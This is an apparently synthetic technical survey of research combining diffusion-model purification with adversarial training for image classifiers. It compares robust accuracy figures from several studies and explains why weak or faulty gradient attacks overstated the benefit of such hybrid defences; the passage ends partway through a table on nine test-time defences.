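# Combining diffusion purification with adversarial training

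## Adversarial training, diffusion purification and how the pair is tested

A small, carefully chosen change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and they have two main families of defence against it. Adversarial training trains the classifier to label attacked images correctly. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and modifies the image before classification to remove the attack. Since 2022, much of the work on purification has used diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. Because one defence acts on the classifier and the other on its input, they are easy to combine, and several research groups have tried. Testing whether the combination does better than either defence alone is much harder, mainly because diffusion models are difficult to attack properly.

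### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 may raise or lower each number in a correctly classified photograph of a ship by up to 8, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. A person still sees the same ship, but the attack succeeds if the changes make the classifier label it "truck".

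Such a combination nearly always exists for an undefended network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked the classifier underlying one purifier at this budget and measured a robust accuracy of 0.0% (*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, 2022). Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a system still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and standard accuracy is the share without an attack. The 8/255 budget (l-infinity) limits the change to each value separately. The other common budget (l2) limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, usually to 0.5 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

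The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the goal as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the weights of the network, and S the set of changes that the budget allows. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over images. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images changed in this way. In practice the two steps alternate. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, Mądry and colleagues ran a seven-step attack, replaced the batch with the result, and updated the weights. Danskin's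 theorem justifies this update for smooth functions. Neural networks do not quite meet its conditions, but the loss still fell steadily.

Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training it reached 87.3%, and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Robust models have since improved on both measures, but their standard accuracy is still lower than that of standard models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with standard models of the same or a related architecture. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models' standard accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average. Many of those pairings are approximate, but the average gap for the 41 exact ones is similar, at 7.92 points. The most robust model on that list has 93.6%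 standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

The other drawback is that adversarial training mainly protects against the type of attack used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reproduces figures for a network trained on l-infinity attacks. It kept 49.0% accuracy against attacks of that type, 19.2% against l2 attacks of Euclidean length 1, and 4.8% against spatial attacks, which bend the picture slightly instead of recolouring it. A network trained on spatial attacks kept 53.9% against those and 0.1% against l-infinity attacks. The later *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) has nearly the same spatial figure for an l-infinity-trained network, 6.34%, but a much higher l2 figure, 59.36%, probably because its l2 budget is smaller. The collapse on spatial attacks therefore looks reliable,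 while the damage under l2 attacks depends on how much the attacker may change the picture.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images and sees no attacks during training. Nie and colleagues built a purifier from one because it should not favour a particular attack type, as a defence trained on that type might. Their method, DiffPure, which became the usual baseline, has three stages.

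First it adds noise to the incoming image x, which may or may not carry an attack:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each of the 3,072 values. Raising the noise level t* lowers α from 1 towards 0, which fades the image and adds more noise. Some papers give t* as a fraction and others as a number of steps, usually out of 1,000. With the common noise schedule, t* = 0.1 (100 steps) makes α about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models normally use pixel values between −1 and 1, where an attack at 8/255 changes a value by at most 0.06. The noise at each pixel is therefore typically about five times as large as the attack.

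Then the reverse process runs from t* back to zero in small steps. At each step a neural network estimates the score, the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable as a picture of its kind. The update moves the image a little that way and adds a small dose of new noise:

dx = −½ β(t) [x + 2 s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

Here s is the score estimate, β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and dw is the new noise. Time runs backwards. Finally, the cleaned image goes to the classifier, which is a standard one in the basic version.

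If purification adds too little noise, part of the attack survives denoising and reaches the classifier. Too much noise hides the object as well as the attack, so the denoiser generates a plausible image that may belong to another class.

Nie and colleagues settled on t* = 0.1 for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.075 for l2. They also gave two pieces of theory. One is a proof that the distribution of attacked images and the distribution of clean images draw closer together as noise accumulates. That is a statement about whole populations of images, and it does not guarantee the label of any single one. The other is a bound on how far the purified image can lie from the clean original:

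distance ≤ (size of the attack) + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

Here γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last two terms grow with the noise, reflecting the damage that purification does to the image. The first term never shrinks, so the bound does not prove that purification removes the attack. That evidence has to come from experiments, which are reliable only if the attack they use is strong.

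### Attacking a purifier

The usual assumption is that the attacker knows everything about the defence, including all the weights, except the random numbers it will draw. The basic tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

next x = Π( x + a · sign(∇L) )

The attacker computes the gradient ∇L, which shows how the loss responds to each pixel value, and shifts every value by a small step a in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the budget back within it. Repeating these steps tens or hundreds of times produces the most harmful image the method can find. Against a robust classifier alone, the attack takes little compute and the gradient is exact. A diffusion purifier complicates the attack because its output is random and the gradient has to pass back through a long chain of denoising steps.

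To deal with the randomness, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied expectation over transformation (EOT), which runs the defence several times on the same image, takes the gradient each time, and steps along the mean. PGD+EOT is PGD with this averaged gradient at every step. A typical test takes 200 steps with 20 runs each, or 4,000 passes through the whole purifier for every image, so most evaluations use only about 500 test images.

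There are several ways to get a gradient through the long chain, and the choice matters a lot. The crudest is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), also from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker runs the purifier normally in the forward pass, then replaces it in the backward pass with a function that is easy to differentiate, usually the identity, as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. This works well when the purifier changes the image only slightly, as with JPEG compression or a mild blur, but diffusion models change it a lot. The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) show structured changes even on clean images, so the identity is a poor approximation and the attack follows the wrong gradient.

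Nie and colleagues wanted something better than BPDA, but ordinary back-propagation stores every intermediate result, so its memory use grows with the number of denoising steps. They instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation alongside the first and needs only constant memory. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it is only as accurate as the numerical solver, and small errors build up along the path.

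Direct back-propagation applies the chain rule to the steps the computer actually took. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) made this practical by attacking a shortened copy of the purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) uses all the original steps. It saves the image at each step and recomputes the rest when computing the gradient. This technique, called checkpointing, roughly doubles the running time.

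Unlike all of these, AutoAttack is a fixed package of attacks, and the attacker still has to supply it with gradients. Croce and Hein (2020) built it, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, because researchers kept testing their own defences with badly tuned PGD. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, the FAB attack, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Of more than 50 published models tested, 13 lost over ten points of robust accuracy. AutoAttack has been the standard test for robust classifiers ever since, and early work on purifiers also adopted it.

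The table gives results for one and the same defence, DiffPure in front of a standard classifier, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | BPDA+EOT | 81.45% | Lee and Kim |
| Adjoint | PGD+EOT | 74.38% | Lee and Kim |
| Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% | Nie and colleagues |
| Direct, shortened run | AutoAttack | 63.60% | Lee and Kim |
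| Direct, shortened run | PGD+EOT | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| Direct, every step | Self-tuning PGD+EOT | 45.69% | Du and colleagues |

The defence is the same in every row, but its apparent robustness falls by more than 35 points from top to bottom. The two lowest figures come from different groups that computed the gradient in different ways. They agree to within about a point, which is some reason to trust them, but they are still upper bounds because a better attack could lower them.

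AutoAttack performs surprisingly poorly against diffusion purification. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes this to gradients that vanish or explode over the long diffusion chain, high memory use and the randomness of purification. AutoAttack has a mode for randomised defences, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that it is sometimes weaker than the standard mode against diffusion purifiers, and uses PGD+EOT with exact gradients instead.

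Against robust classifiers, AutoAttack is stronger than PGD, the reverse of the order for purifiers. Lee and Kim tested a robust classifier with the same architecture as the classifier behind DiffPure, and its accuracy was 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. A fair comparison of the two defences may therefore need a different attack for each. Under AutoAttack alone, the robust classifier (63.38%) and the purifier (63.60%) score about the same, but under the stronger attack for each, the robust classifier leads by more than 16 points.

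A weak attack makes a randomised defence look better than it is, because robust accuracy counts every image on which the attack failed, for whatever reason. Croce and colleagues note that a perturbation short of the worst case gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. When the defence draws new noise on every run, the gradient changes between runs, so successive attack steps partly cancel. The attack stalls, and the stalled images are counted as robust. Athalye and colleagues showed this on a defence that switches off neurons at random, which its designers had tested with a single gradient step. A full iterative attack that averaged over ten runs per step reduced its accuracy to 0% at a perturbation size of roughly 8/255. Randomness may also provide some protection, but a test with a weak attack cannot show whether the attack failed because of that protection or because it was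 weak.

Scoring adds noise because the same attacked image can pass on one run and fail on the next. Du and colleagues repeated an attack three times on the same 60 images, scored each image on a single run, and got pass rates of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. When they averaged the predictions over 50 runs per image, the three results were between 55.00% and 58.33%. Scoring can also understate the defence's robustness if the tester counts an image as broken when any run fails. The DiffAttack evaluation had reported 46.88% for DiffPure. Du and colleagues ran the same attack, scored the resulting images over 50 runs, and got 61.57%.

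### Comparing a hybrid with its parts

Adversarial training can be added to a purification system in three ways. An adversarially trained classifier can replace the standard one behind the purifier. Nie and colleagues tried this and reported a gain, measured with adjoint gradients. The purifier's own training can also include attacked images. Finally, gradients from a separate, adversarially trained network can guide the denoising. This report calls any such system a hybrid.

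To evaluate a hybrid, let A be the robust accuracy of a robust classifier alone, P that of the purifier with a standard classifier, and H that of the hybrid. All three must be measured under the same budget, each with an attack suited to the system. The purifier then contributes H − A, the gain from adding it to the robust classifier, and adversarial training contributes H − P. The gains add up when both differences are positive, meaning that H is higher than both A and P. This does not require H to equal A + P, which would be impossible for a robust classifier at 65% and a purifier at 45% because the sum exceeds 100%.

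Comparing the hybrid with only one of its components can easily mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 65%, P is 45% and H is 55%. A paper on purification would naturally compare H with P and correctly report that adversarial training adds ten points. But the hybrid is ten points worse than the robust classifier it contains, so the system would do better without the purifier and use less computing time.

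Now suppose that the researchers use a weak attack, which overstates the robustness of any system containing a diffusion model. They might measure P at 70% and H at 75%, while A stays at 65% because it has no randomness to hinder the attack. The hybrid appears to beat both parts. H − A, the difference that matters most for judging the purifier, has gone from −10 to +10 points without any change to the systems. H − P is distorted less, falling only from 10 to 5 points, because both systems contain a purifier and the errors partly cancel.

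Small differences in robust accuracy may be due to chance, even under a good attack. With 512 test images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points. Standard accuracy also matters in the comparison, because a hybrid can lose some of it to adversarial training and more when the purifier removes detail.

Before diffusion purifiers existed, Athalye and colleagues tested PixelDefend, which purifies images with an older kind of generative model. With a standard classifier, PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy at roughly 8/255. With a robust classifier, it was no more robust than that classifier alone, so H − A was zero.

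Their other case was thermometer encoding, which recodes each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros before classification rather than purifying the image. Using their own attack, its designers reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. Athalye and colleagues attacked both versions with BPDA and found 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding lowered robust accuracy by about 20 points. They attributed the drop to training the hybrid against its designers' weak attack, which did not teach it to resist a strong one.

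## A diffusion purifier in front of a robust classifier

The simplest hybrid needs no new training. In 2022 Nie and colleagues replaced the standard classifier behind DiffPure with a robust one and reported that the pair resisted attacks better than either part alone. A year later Lee and Kim tested the same idea with better gradients but found that the robust classifier did better without the purifier. Later evidence supports Lee and Kim for l-infinity attacks, but the question is still open for l2 attacks.

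### The 2022 experiment

For the robust classifier, Nie and colleagues chose a network from Rebuffi and colleagues, one of the strongest available at the time, whose adversarial training used extra images from outside CIFAR-10. They purified each test image with DiffPure at its usual noise levels, then gave the result to this network.

Nie and colleagues attacked the purifier and classifier together with AutoAttack, limiting perturbations to 8/255 in l-infinity norm and 0.5 in l2 norm. They usually tested on 512 images. The attack computed each gradient with the adjoint method and averaged it over 20 runs. They ran both AutoAttack's standard mode and its mode for randomised defences, and reported the lower accuracy.

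The paper shows the hybrid's results only as a bar chart without numbers. For the two parts, the published figures are these:

| Budget | Robust classifier alone (A) | DiffPure with a standard classifier (P) |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 68.56% | 71.29% |
| l2, 0.5 | 81.44% | 80.60% |

The hybrid's bar is the highest at both budgets, which puts H above 71.29% in one case and above 81.44% in the other. Nie and colleagues add that the gain over DiffPure with a standard classifier was larger for l2, where the robust classifier was already level with the purifier. They concluded that DiffPure could improve existing robust classifiers. (The chart's caption gives the architecture as "WideResNet-76-10", probably a misprint for the WideResNet-70-16 in their tables. The two numbers stand for a network's depth and width.)

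The DiffPure paper reports three checks of its gradients. For data that follow a one-dimensional Gaussian, a formula gives the exact gradient, and the adjoint method's error shrank steadily as the solver took smaller steps. On the real purifier, steps ten times smaller hardly changed the robust accuracy. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, left DiffPure with 85.42% accuracy, against 70.64% under AutoAttack. The paper presents this gap as a sign that the gradients were sound.

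None of these checks is conclusive. The score of a Gaussian is linear, while the score in DiffPure comes from a deep network and is far less regular. Square Attack compares the outputs of slightly different images, and a defence that draws new noise on every run makes those comparisons unreliable, so a weak result from Square Attack is poor evidence that a gradient attack is strong.

### The 2023 re-test

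When Lee and Kim computed gradients by direct back-propagation instead of the adjoint method, DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD+EOT fell by 27.5 points. Two further experiments link this drop to the quality of the gradient.

One experiment used a version of the purifier that adds no noise while denoising and takes only ten steps. That is short enough for ordinary back-propagation, so the attacker doesn't need to approximate the gradient. Accuracy under attack was 70.47% with gradients from the adjoint method and 35.96% with back-propagation. The purifier, the budget and the kind of attack were the same, so the difference of more than 34 points comes from how the gradient was computed.

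In the other experiment, they varied the number of denoising steps in the shortened copy of DiffPure that the attacker differentiates. The real purifier takes 100 steps. The attack reduced accuracy to 46.84% with a 20-step copy, 50.12% with a 10-step copy, and only 62.93% with a 4-step copy. An evaluation that used only the 4-step copy would have overstated accuracy under attack by about 16 points.

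Lee and Kim then put a purifier in front of two robust classifiers. One was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss has separate terms for standard accuracy and robustness. The other, from Gowal and colleagues, was also trained on images made by a generative model. The purifier added noise over 100 or 200 forward steps and removed it in only five, so the attacker could compute exact gradients through the whole defence. The attack was PGD+EOT with 200 steps, 20 runs per step and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

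These results provide A and H. For P, the purifier with a standard classifier, the best match is Lee and Kim's separate comparison of denoising methods, where the common DDPM sampler gets 44.77% at 100 steps and 50.43% at 200.

| Robust classifier | t* (steps) | A | P | H | H − A | H − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 100 | 55.32% | 44.77% | 54.02% | −1.30 | +9.25 |
| TRADES | 200 | 55.32% | 50.43% | 51.52% | −3.80 | +1.09 |
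| Gowal and colleagues | 100 | 69.03% | 44.77% | 58.24% | −10.79 | +13.47 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 200 | 69.03% | 50.43% | 52.97% | −16.06 | +2.54 |

The purifier works better with a robust classifier than with a standard one (H − P is positive in every row), but the robust classifier performs better without the purifier (H − A is negative in every row). The stronger the robust classifier is, the more the purifier reduces its performance.

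The H − P column is the less certain of the two because its numbers come from different experiments. P is for a WideResNet-28-10, while the network from Gowal and colleagues is probably the larger WideResNet-70-16, which has the same 69.03% elsewhere in the study. With a standard WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure scored 51.13%, 4.29 points more than with the smaller network. If the same correction applies here, the gain from the robust classifier falls from 13 points to about 9 at 100 steps and disappears at 200 steps.

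Lee and Kim also do not say which sampler their hybrids use. DDPM adds a little new noise at every denoising step, and the alternative, DDIM, adds none. With DDIM, P would be 37.15% at 100 steps and 51.29% at 200. That would raise H − P by nearly eight points at 100 steps and reduce it by about one at 200.

Neither problem affects H − A, which compares the same classifier with and without a purifier, but the choice of attack on the classifier alone does. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of the network from Gowal and colleagues to 66.10%. Relative to that baseline, the purifier lowers accuracy by 7.9 points at 100 steps and 13.1 at 200, still far more than chance would explain with 512 images. The 1.3-point loss for TRADES at 100 steps is too small to mean much.

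Lee and Kim did not test Nie and colleagues' hybrid, but they re-tested both of its parts. The classifier from Rebuffi and colleagues had 66.56% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, two points below the 2022 figure. The robust accuracy of DiffPure with a standard WideResNet-70-16 fell from 71.29% to 51.13%. To match the robust classifier alone, the hybrid would have to score more than 15 points above DiffPure with the standard classifier. No robust classifier in the table above added that much.

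### The effect of more noise

The same figures show how much the choice of classifier matters at each noise level. Without a purifier, the network from Gowal and colleagues is 13.7 points more robust than TRADES, and a standard classifier is at or near zero. With 100 forward steps, the gap between the two robust networks shrinks to 4.2 points. With 200 steps it is 1.5 points, and the standard classifier is close behind:

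| Classifier | No purifier | t* = 100 | t* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 0% | 44.77% | 50.43% |
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

At 200 steps the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.58, nearly twice that at 100 steps. The purifier has to reconstruct much of the image, and robust accuracy ends up between 50% and 53% whichever classifier is used. Going from 100 to 200 steps raises robust accuracy by 5.7 points with the standard classifier and lowers it by 2.5 and 5.3 points with the robust ones. A noise level that works well with a standard classifier is therefore a bad default for a hybrid.

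### Three purifiers, two robust classifiers

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) made a second such comparison, with more purifiers and attacks. It tested DiffPure, GDMP and LM. GDMP runs four short rounds of noising and denoising, and steers each back towards the input image. LM adjusts the image, within a fixed distance of the input, so that the diffusion model can predict the noise added to it more accurately. One robust classifier was trained with TRADES and the other with AWP, a variant of adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images.

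Different random runs of a purifier can be vulnerable to different changes in the image, and their gradients then partly cancel when EOT averages them. The study's own attack, DiffHammer, gives more weight to the runs that share a vulnerability. For DiffPure with a standard WideResNet-70-16 at 8/255, accuracy was 52.73% under PGD+EOT and 42.54% under DiffHammer.

Wang and colleagues scored each attacked image on ten new purification runs, and reported both the average accuracy and the share of images classified correctly in all ten. They tried four attacks on every hybrid. Since measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, the table gives each hybrid's lowest average across the four attacks.

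| Robust classifier | Purifier | A | P | H | H − A | H − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | DiffPure | 60.0% | 42.54% | 51.75% | −8.3 | +9.2 |
| AWP | GDMP | 60.0% | 41.64% | 58.26% | −1.7 | +16.6 |
| AWP | LM | 60.0% | 16.15% | 56.48% | −3.5 | +40.3 |
| TRADES | DiffPure | 53.1% | 42.54% | 49.27% | −3.8 | +6.7 |
| TRADES | GDMP | 53.1% | 41.64% | 51.57% | −1.5 | +9.9 |
| TRADES | LM | 53.1% | 16.15% | 53.10% | 0.0 | +37.0 |

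No purifier raised the robust accuracy of either classifier. Several of the losses are small enough to be due to chance, but the 8-point loss for DiffPure with AWP is not. The source of the robustness is clearest in the LM rows. LM protects a standard classifier very poorly, so nearly all of the hybrid's 53% to 56% robust accuracy must come from adversarial training.

Wang and colleagues write that purification weakened the robust classifier "in most cases" and helped in a few. The gains appeared only under attacks that were weaker than another attack in the same test. For example, DiffHammer reduced the accuracy of LM in front of AWP to 56.48%, 3.5 points below AWP alone. Under PGD+EOT, the same system scored 69.37%, nine points above AWP alone, which by itself would have supported the claim that the benefits of the two defences add up.

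Their figure for TRADES without a purifier, 53.1%, is also relevant to the earlier re-test because it is about two points below Lee and Kim's 55.32% under PGD. If the two studies used the same network, as seems likely, Lee and Kim's TRADES hybrid was 0.9 points better than the classifier alone at 100 steps and 1.6 points worse at 200. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, so the evidence against the purifier comes mainly from the stronger classifiers.

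The comparison looks much worse for the hybrids when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, as in a face-recognition login that allows several attempts. A robust classifier without a purifier gives the same answer every time, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker. A hybrid draws new noise on each attempt, so the attacker needs only one draw that makes it fail. With DiffPure and AWP, 35.15% of images survived all ten runs, compared with 60.0% for AWP alone. Across the six hybrids, adding the purifier lowered this figure by between 11.7 and 24.8 points.

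The crudest attack, BPDA, was surprisingly effective against the hybrids. Under BPDA, DiffPure with a standard classifier kept 70.74% accuracy, about 28 points more than under the best attack. With AWP as the classifier, it kept 53.53%, less than two points more than under the best attack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which makes the classifier's gradients smaller and smoother, so the changes to the image computed from different purification runs are more alike.

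This makes the negative result more reliable, since it does not depend on an error-prone calculation through the diffusion model. It also makes the 2022 result harder to explain. Nie and colleagues used BPDA to compare DiffPure with other purifiers, but they did not report BPDA results for the hybrid. If their hybrid behaved like the one with AWP, BPDA would have reduced its accuracy below that of its classifier alone.

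### Stronger tests of the purifier alone

Several later studies attacked diffusion purifiers without a robust classifier behind them. Their results are directly relevant to P, and also relevant to H because the attacker faces the same purifier in both systems.

*ADBM* (2024), which proposes a different purifier, first re-tested DiffPure using PGD+EOT with full gradients and measured a robust accuracy of 45.83%, within about a point of Lee and Kim's figure. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then examined the code behind the existing full-gradient attacks and found errors in all of it. In some cases, for example, rounding made the backward pass call the diffusion model at slightly different timesteps from the forward pass. DiffHammer's code also used a faulty version of Lee and Kim's shortened purifier.

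The table shows their corrected results beside those of Wang and colleagues, for DiffPure with a standard WideResNet-70-16 at 8/255.

| Attack | Scoring rule | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffHammer | Average of ten runs | 42.54% | Wang and colleagues |
| DiffHammer | Correct on all ten runs | 22.66% | Wang and colleagues |
| DiffHammer, corrected gradients | Correct on all ten runs | 10.16% | Kassis and colleagues |
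| AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Correct on all ten runs | 17.19% | Kassis and colleagues |
| AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Majority vote of ten runs | 39.45% | Kassis and colleagues |

Under the older rule of one purification per image, AutoAttack with corrected gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05% in only ten steps. AutoAttack's weakness against purifiers in earlier studies therefore seems to have come largely from incorrect gradients.

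Majority voting changes both the defence and the scoring. The system purifies the image ten times and returns the most common label. This raises DiffPure's score to 39.45%, more than double its score under the all-ten rule but still well below those of the robust classifiers. Voting could also help a hybrid against repeated submissions, but neither comparison with robust classifiers included a hybrid with voting.

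These corrections probably make the hybrids look worse, because the errors affect gradients through the purifier and fixing them can lower H and P without changing A. GDMP's results could fall the most. Its steering depends on the input image, and the earlier programs left out that route from the input to the final answer. With the route included, GDMP with a standard classifier fell to 16.8% by majority vote and 7.03% by the all-ten rule. The small losses of 1.5 and 1.7 points for GDMP in the hybrid comparison may therefore be understated.

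The ranking of the purifier and the robust classifier also changes on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 44.39% for DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2 and 39.25% for a robust classifier of the same architecture. Kassis and colleagues measured 29.69% for that purifier by majority vote over eight runs, and 12.11% when all eight had to be correct. With the majority vote figure, the purifier goes from about five points ahead of the robust classifier to nearly ten points behind, although the two groups used different test images. Neither hybrid comparison covers ImageNet.

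Kassis and colleagues also tried smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of how different two pictures look to people. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%, even with majority voting over 128 runs. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on a DiffPure variant with a newer diffusion model and reported 0.0% accuracy on 64 images in each of three trials. These changes can exceed 8/255 at individual pixels, so the results are not comparable with the figures for A above. They still weaken the argument that a purifier adds protection against attacks that adversarial training did not cover.

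### Why the purifier lowers robust accuracy

Weak attacks are the best-supported explanation for the disagreement between the 2022 and 2023 results. When Lee and Kim changed only the gradient in their test on the ten-step purifier, robust accuracy changed by 34 points. The evidence for the hybrid itself is less direct, because their re-test also changed the robust classifier, the attack and the number of denoising steps, and neither they nor Wang and colleagues attacked the original pair of networks. Still, the original gain depended on adjoint gradients, and no hybrid in the later comparisons kept a gain under the best attack tried on it.

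A better attack explains why the gain vanished, but for the hybrid to perform worse than its classifier alone, the purifier must also be hurting performance.

Part of the damage comes from lost detail, since purification causes mistakes even on unattacked images. In Wang and colleagues' test, DiffPure with a standard classifier labelled 90.98% of these images correctly on average, but only 76.56% correctly in every one of ten runs. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes require finer distinctions, average standard accuracy was 53.18%. A robust classifier has to work from the same degraded images, but neither comparison reports the hybrids' standard accuracy, so it is unknown how much accuracy they lose this way.

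Preserving more detail does not solve the problem, since it can preserve the attack as well. Lee and Kim tested GDMP with a standard classifier, first without steering and then with two kinds of steering towards the input:

| Steering towards the input | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD+EOT) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 38.44% |
| By pixel difference | 89.96% | 24.06% |
| By structural similarity | 93.75% | 6.88% |

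Each gain in standard accuracy came with a larger loss of robustness. The choice of sampler involves a similar trade-off. In *ADBM*, DiffPure reached 93.50% standard and 41.21% robust accuracy with DDIM, compared with 90.49% and 45.83% with DDPM. Averaging many purification runs can also recover detail. With 200 forward steps and 40 runs, Lee and Kim gained 8.17 points of standard accuracy, but robust accuracy stayed about the same. Lost detail is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

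Another possibility is that purified images are unlike anything the robust classifier saw in training. It learnt to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value in real photographs, but DiffPure redraws parts of the picture, and nothing keeps its output within 8/255 of the original. The comparison by Wang and colleagues offers some support for this explanation. GDMP steers its output towards the input, LM keeps its output within a fixed distance of it, and both harmed the robust classifiers less than DiffPure did. If lost detail were the only cause, LM should have done the most harm, because with a standard classifier it had the lowest standard accuracy of the three, 87.77%. But the three purifiers differ in many ways, and the proper test is to retrain the classifier on purified images, which none of these studies did.

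The attacker may also be able to use the diffusion model itself. Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack using gradients through the whole defence steers the denoising process towards images that the classifier will mislabel. If the purifier turns a photograph of a ship into an image that looks like a truck, even a robust classifier will correctly call it a truck. This would explain why all three classifiers were within three points of each other at 200 forward steps, where the diffusion model changes the image most. However, the theorem describes what the attack optimises and does not establish how often the steering succeeds. Human labels for the purified images would show whether the class had changed, but neither of the two hybrid comparisons includes them.

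### The untested l2 result

Both comparisons with robust classifiers used only l-infinity attacks, so the l2 part of Nie and colleagues' claim has not been directly retested. A gain is more plausible under l2 attacks, because the purifier's accuracy is closer to the robust classifier's. At an l2 budget of 0.5, Lee and Kim measured 82.32% for the classifier from Rebuffi and colleagues under AutoAttack, and 82.97% for DiffPure with a standard classifier of the same size under PGD+EOT. The corresponding l-infinity figures differ by more than 15 points.

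DiffHammer later lowered DiffPure's l2 robust accuracy to 74.49% on average over ten runs, and to 41.41% when an image counted only if all ten runs classified it correctly. With a single submission, DiffPure is about eight points behind the robust classifier's 82.32%, roughly half the l-infinity gap. To show a gain, an l2 hybrid would need to exceed 82.32% under an attack at least as strong as DiffHammer.

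## Nine test-time defences compared with the classifiers beneath them

Other add-ons besides diffusion purifiers have also failed to help robust classifiers. In 2022, Croce and colleagues attacked nine published defences that run extra computation on every test image, and compared each one with the classifier beneath it. Of the five classifiers that were already robust, four became less robust with the defence and the fifth did not improve.

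Most of the nine are not diffusion methods. Yoon and colleagues come closest, adding Gaussian noise and removing it with a score network, but they used a standard classifier. The audit is still relevant to purifiers in front of robust classifiers because it measures the same difference, H − A, and because four of the five defences on robust classifiers rewrite the input. Those four contain no diffusion model, so the lack of a gain for DiffPure with a robust classifier is not unique to diffusion.

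### The defences and the results

SODEF is the only one of the defences on robust classifiers that does not change the image. It is designed to stabilise the features inside the network (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021, *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*). *AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) adjusts the image until an auxiliary network no longer detects an attack. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) adjusts it to make the classifier more confident. Hedge Defense, from Wu and colleagues, raises the loss for all classes at once, on the theory that a wrong prediction is easier to change than a right one. Mao and colleagues adjust the image until altered copies of it produce similar features.

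The other four defences had standard or weak classifiers. In *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) train the classifier on a second task that needs no labels, such as giving the same output for two altered copies of an image. At test time they adjust the image so that the classifier does better on that task. Qian and colleagues take a single gradient step guided by a discriminator, and Chen and colleagues correct the activations inside the network.

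The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for Chen and colleagues. Running time is given as a multiple of the classifier's own.

| Defence | Classifier | Cost | Originally reported | Audit: defence (classifier alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues (SODEF) | Robust | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% (53.9%) |
| Wu and colleagues (Hedge Defense) | Robust | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% (63.0%) |
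| Alfarra and colleagues (anti-adversary) | Robust | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% (66.6%) |
| Hwang and colleagues (AID-Purifier) | Robust | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% (49.3%) |
| Mao and colleagues | Robust | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% (59.4%) |
| Yoon and colleagues | Standard | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% (0.0%) |
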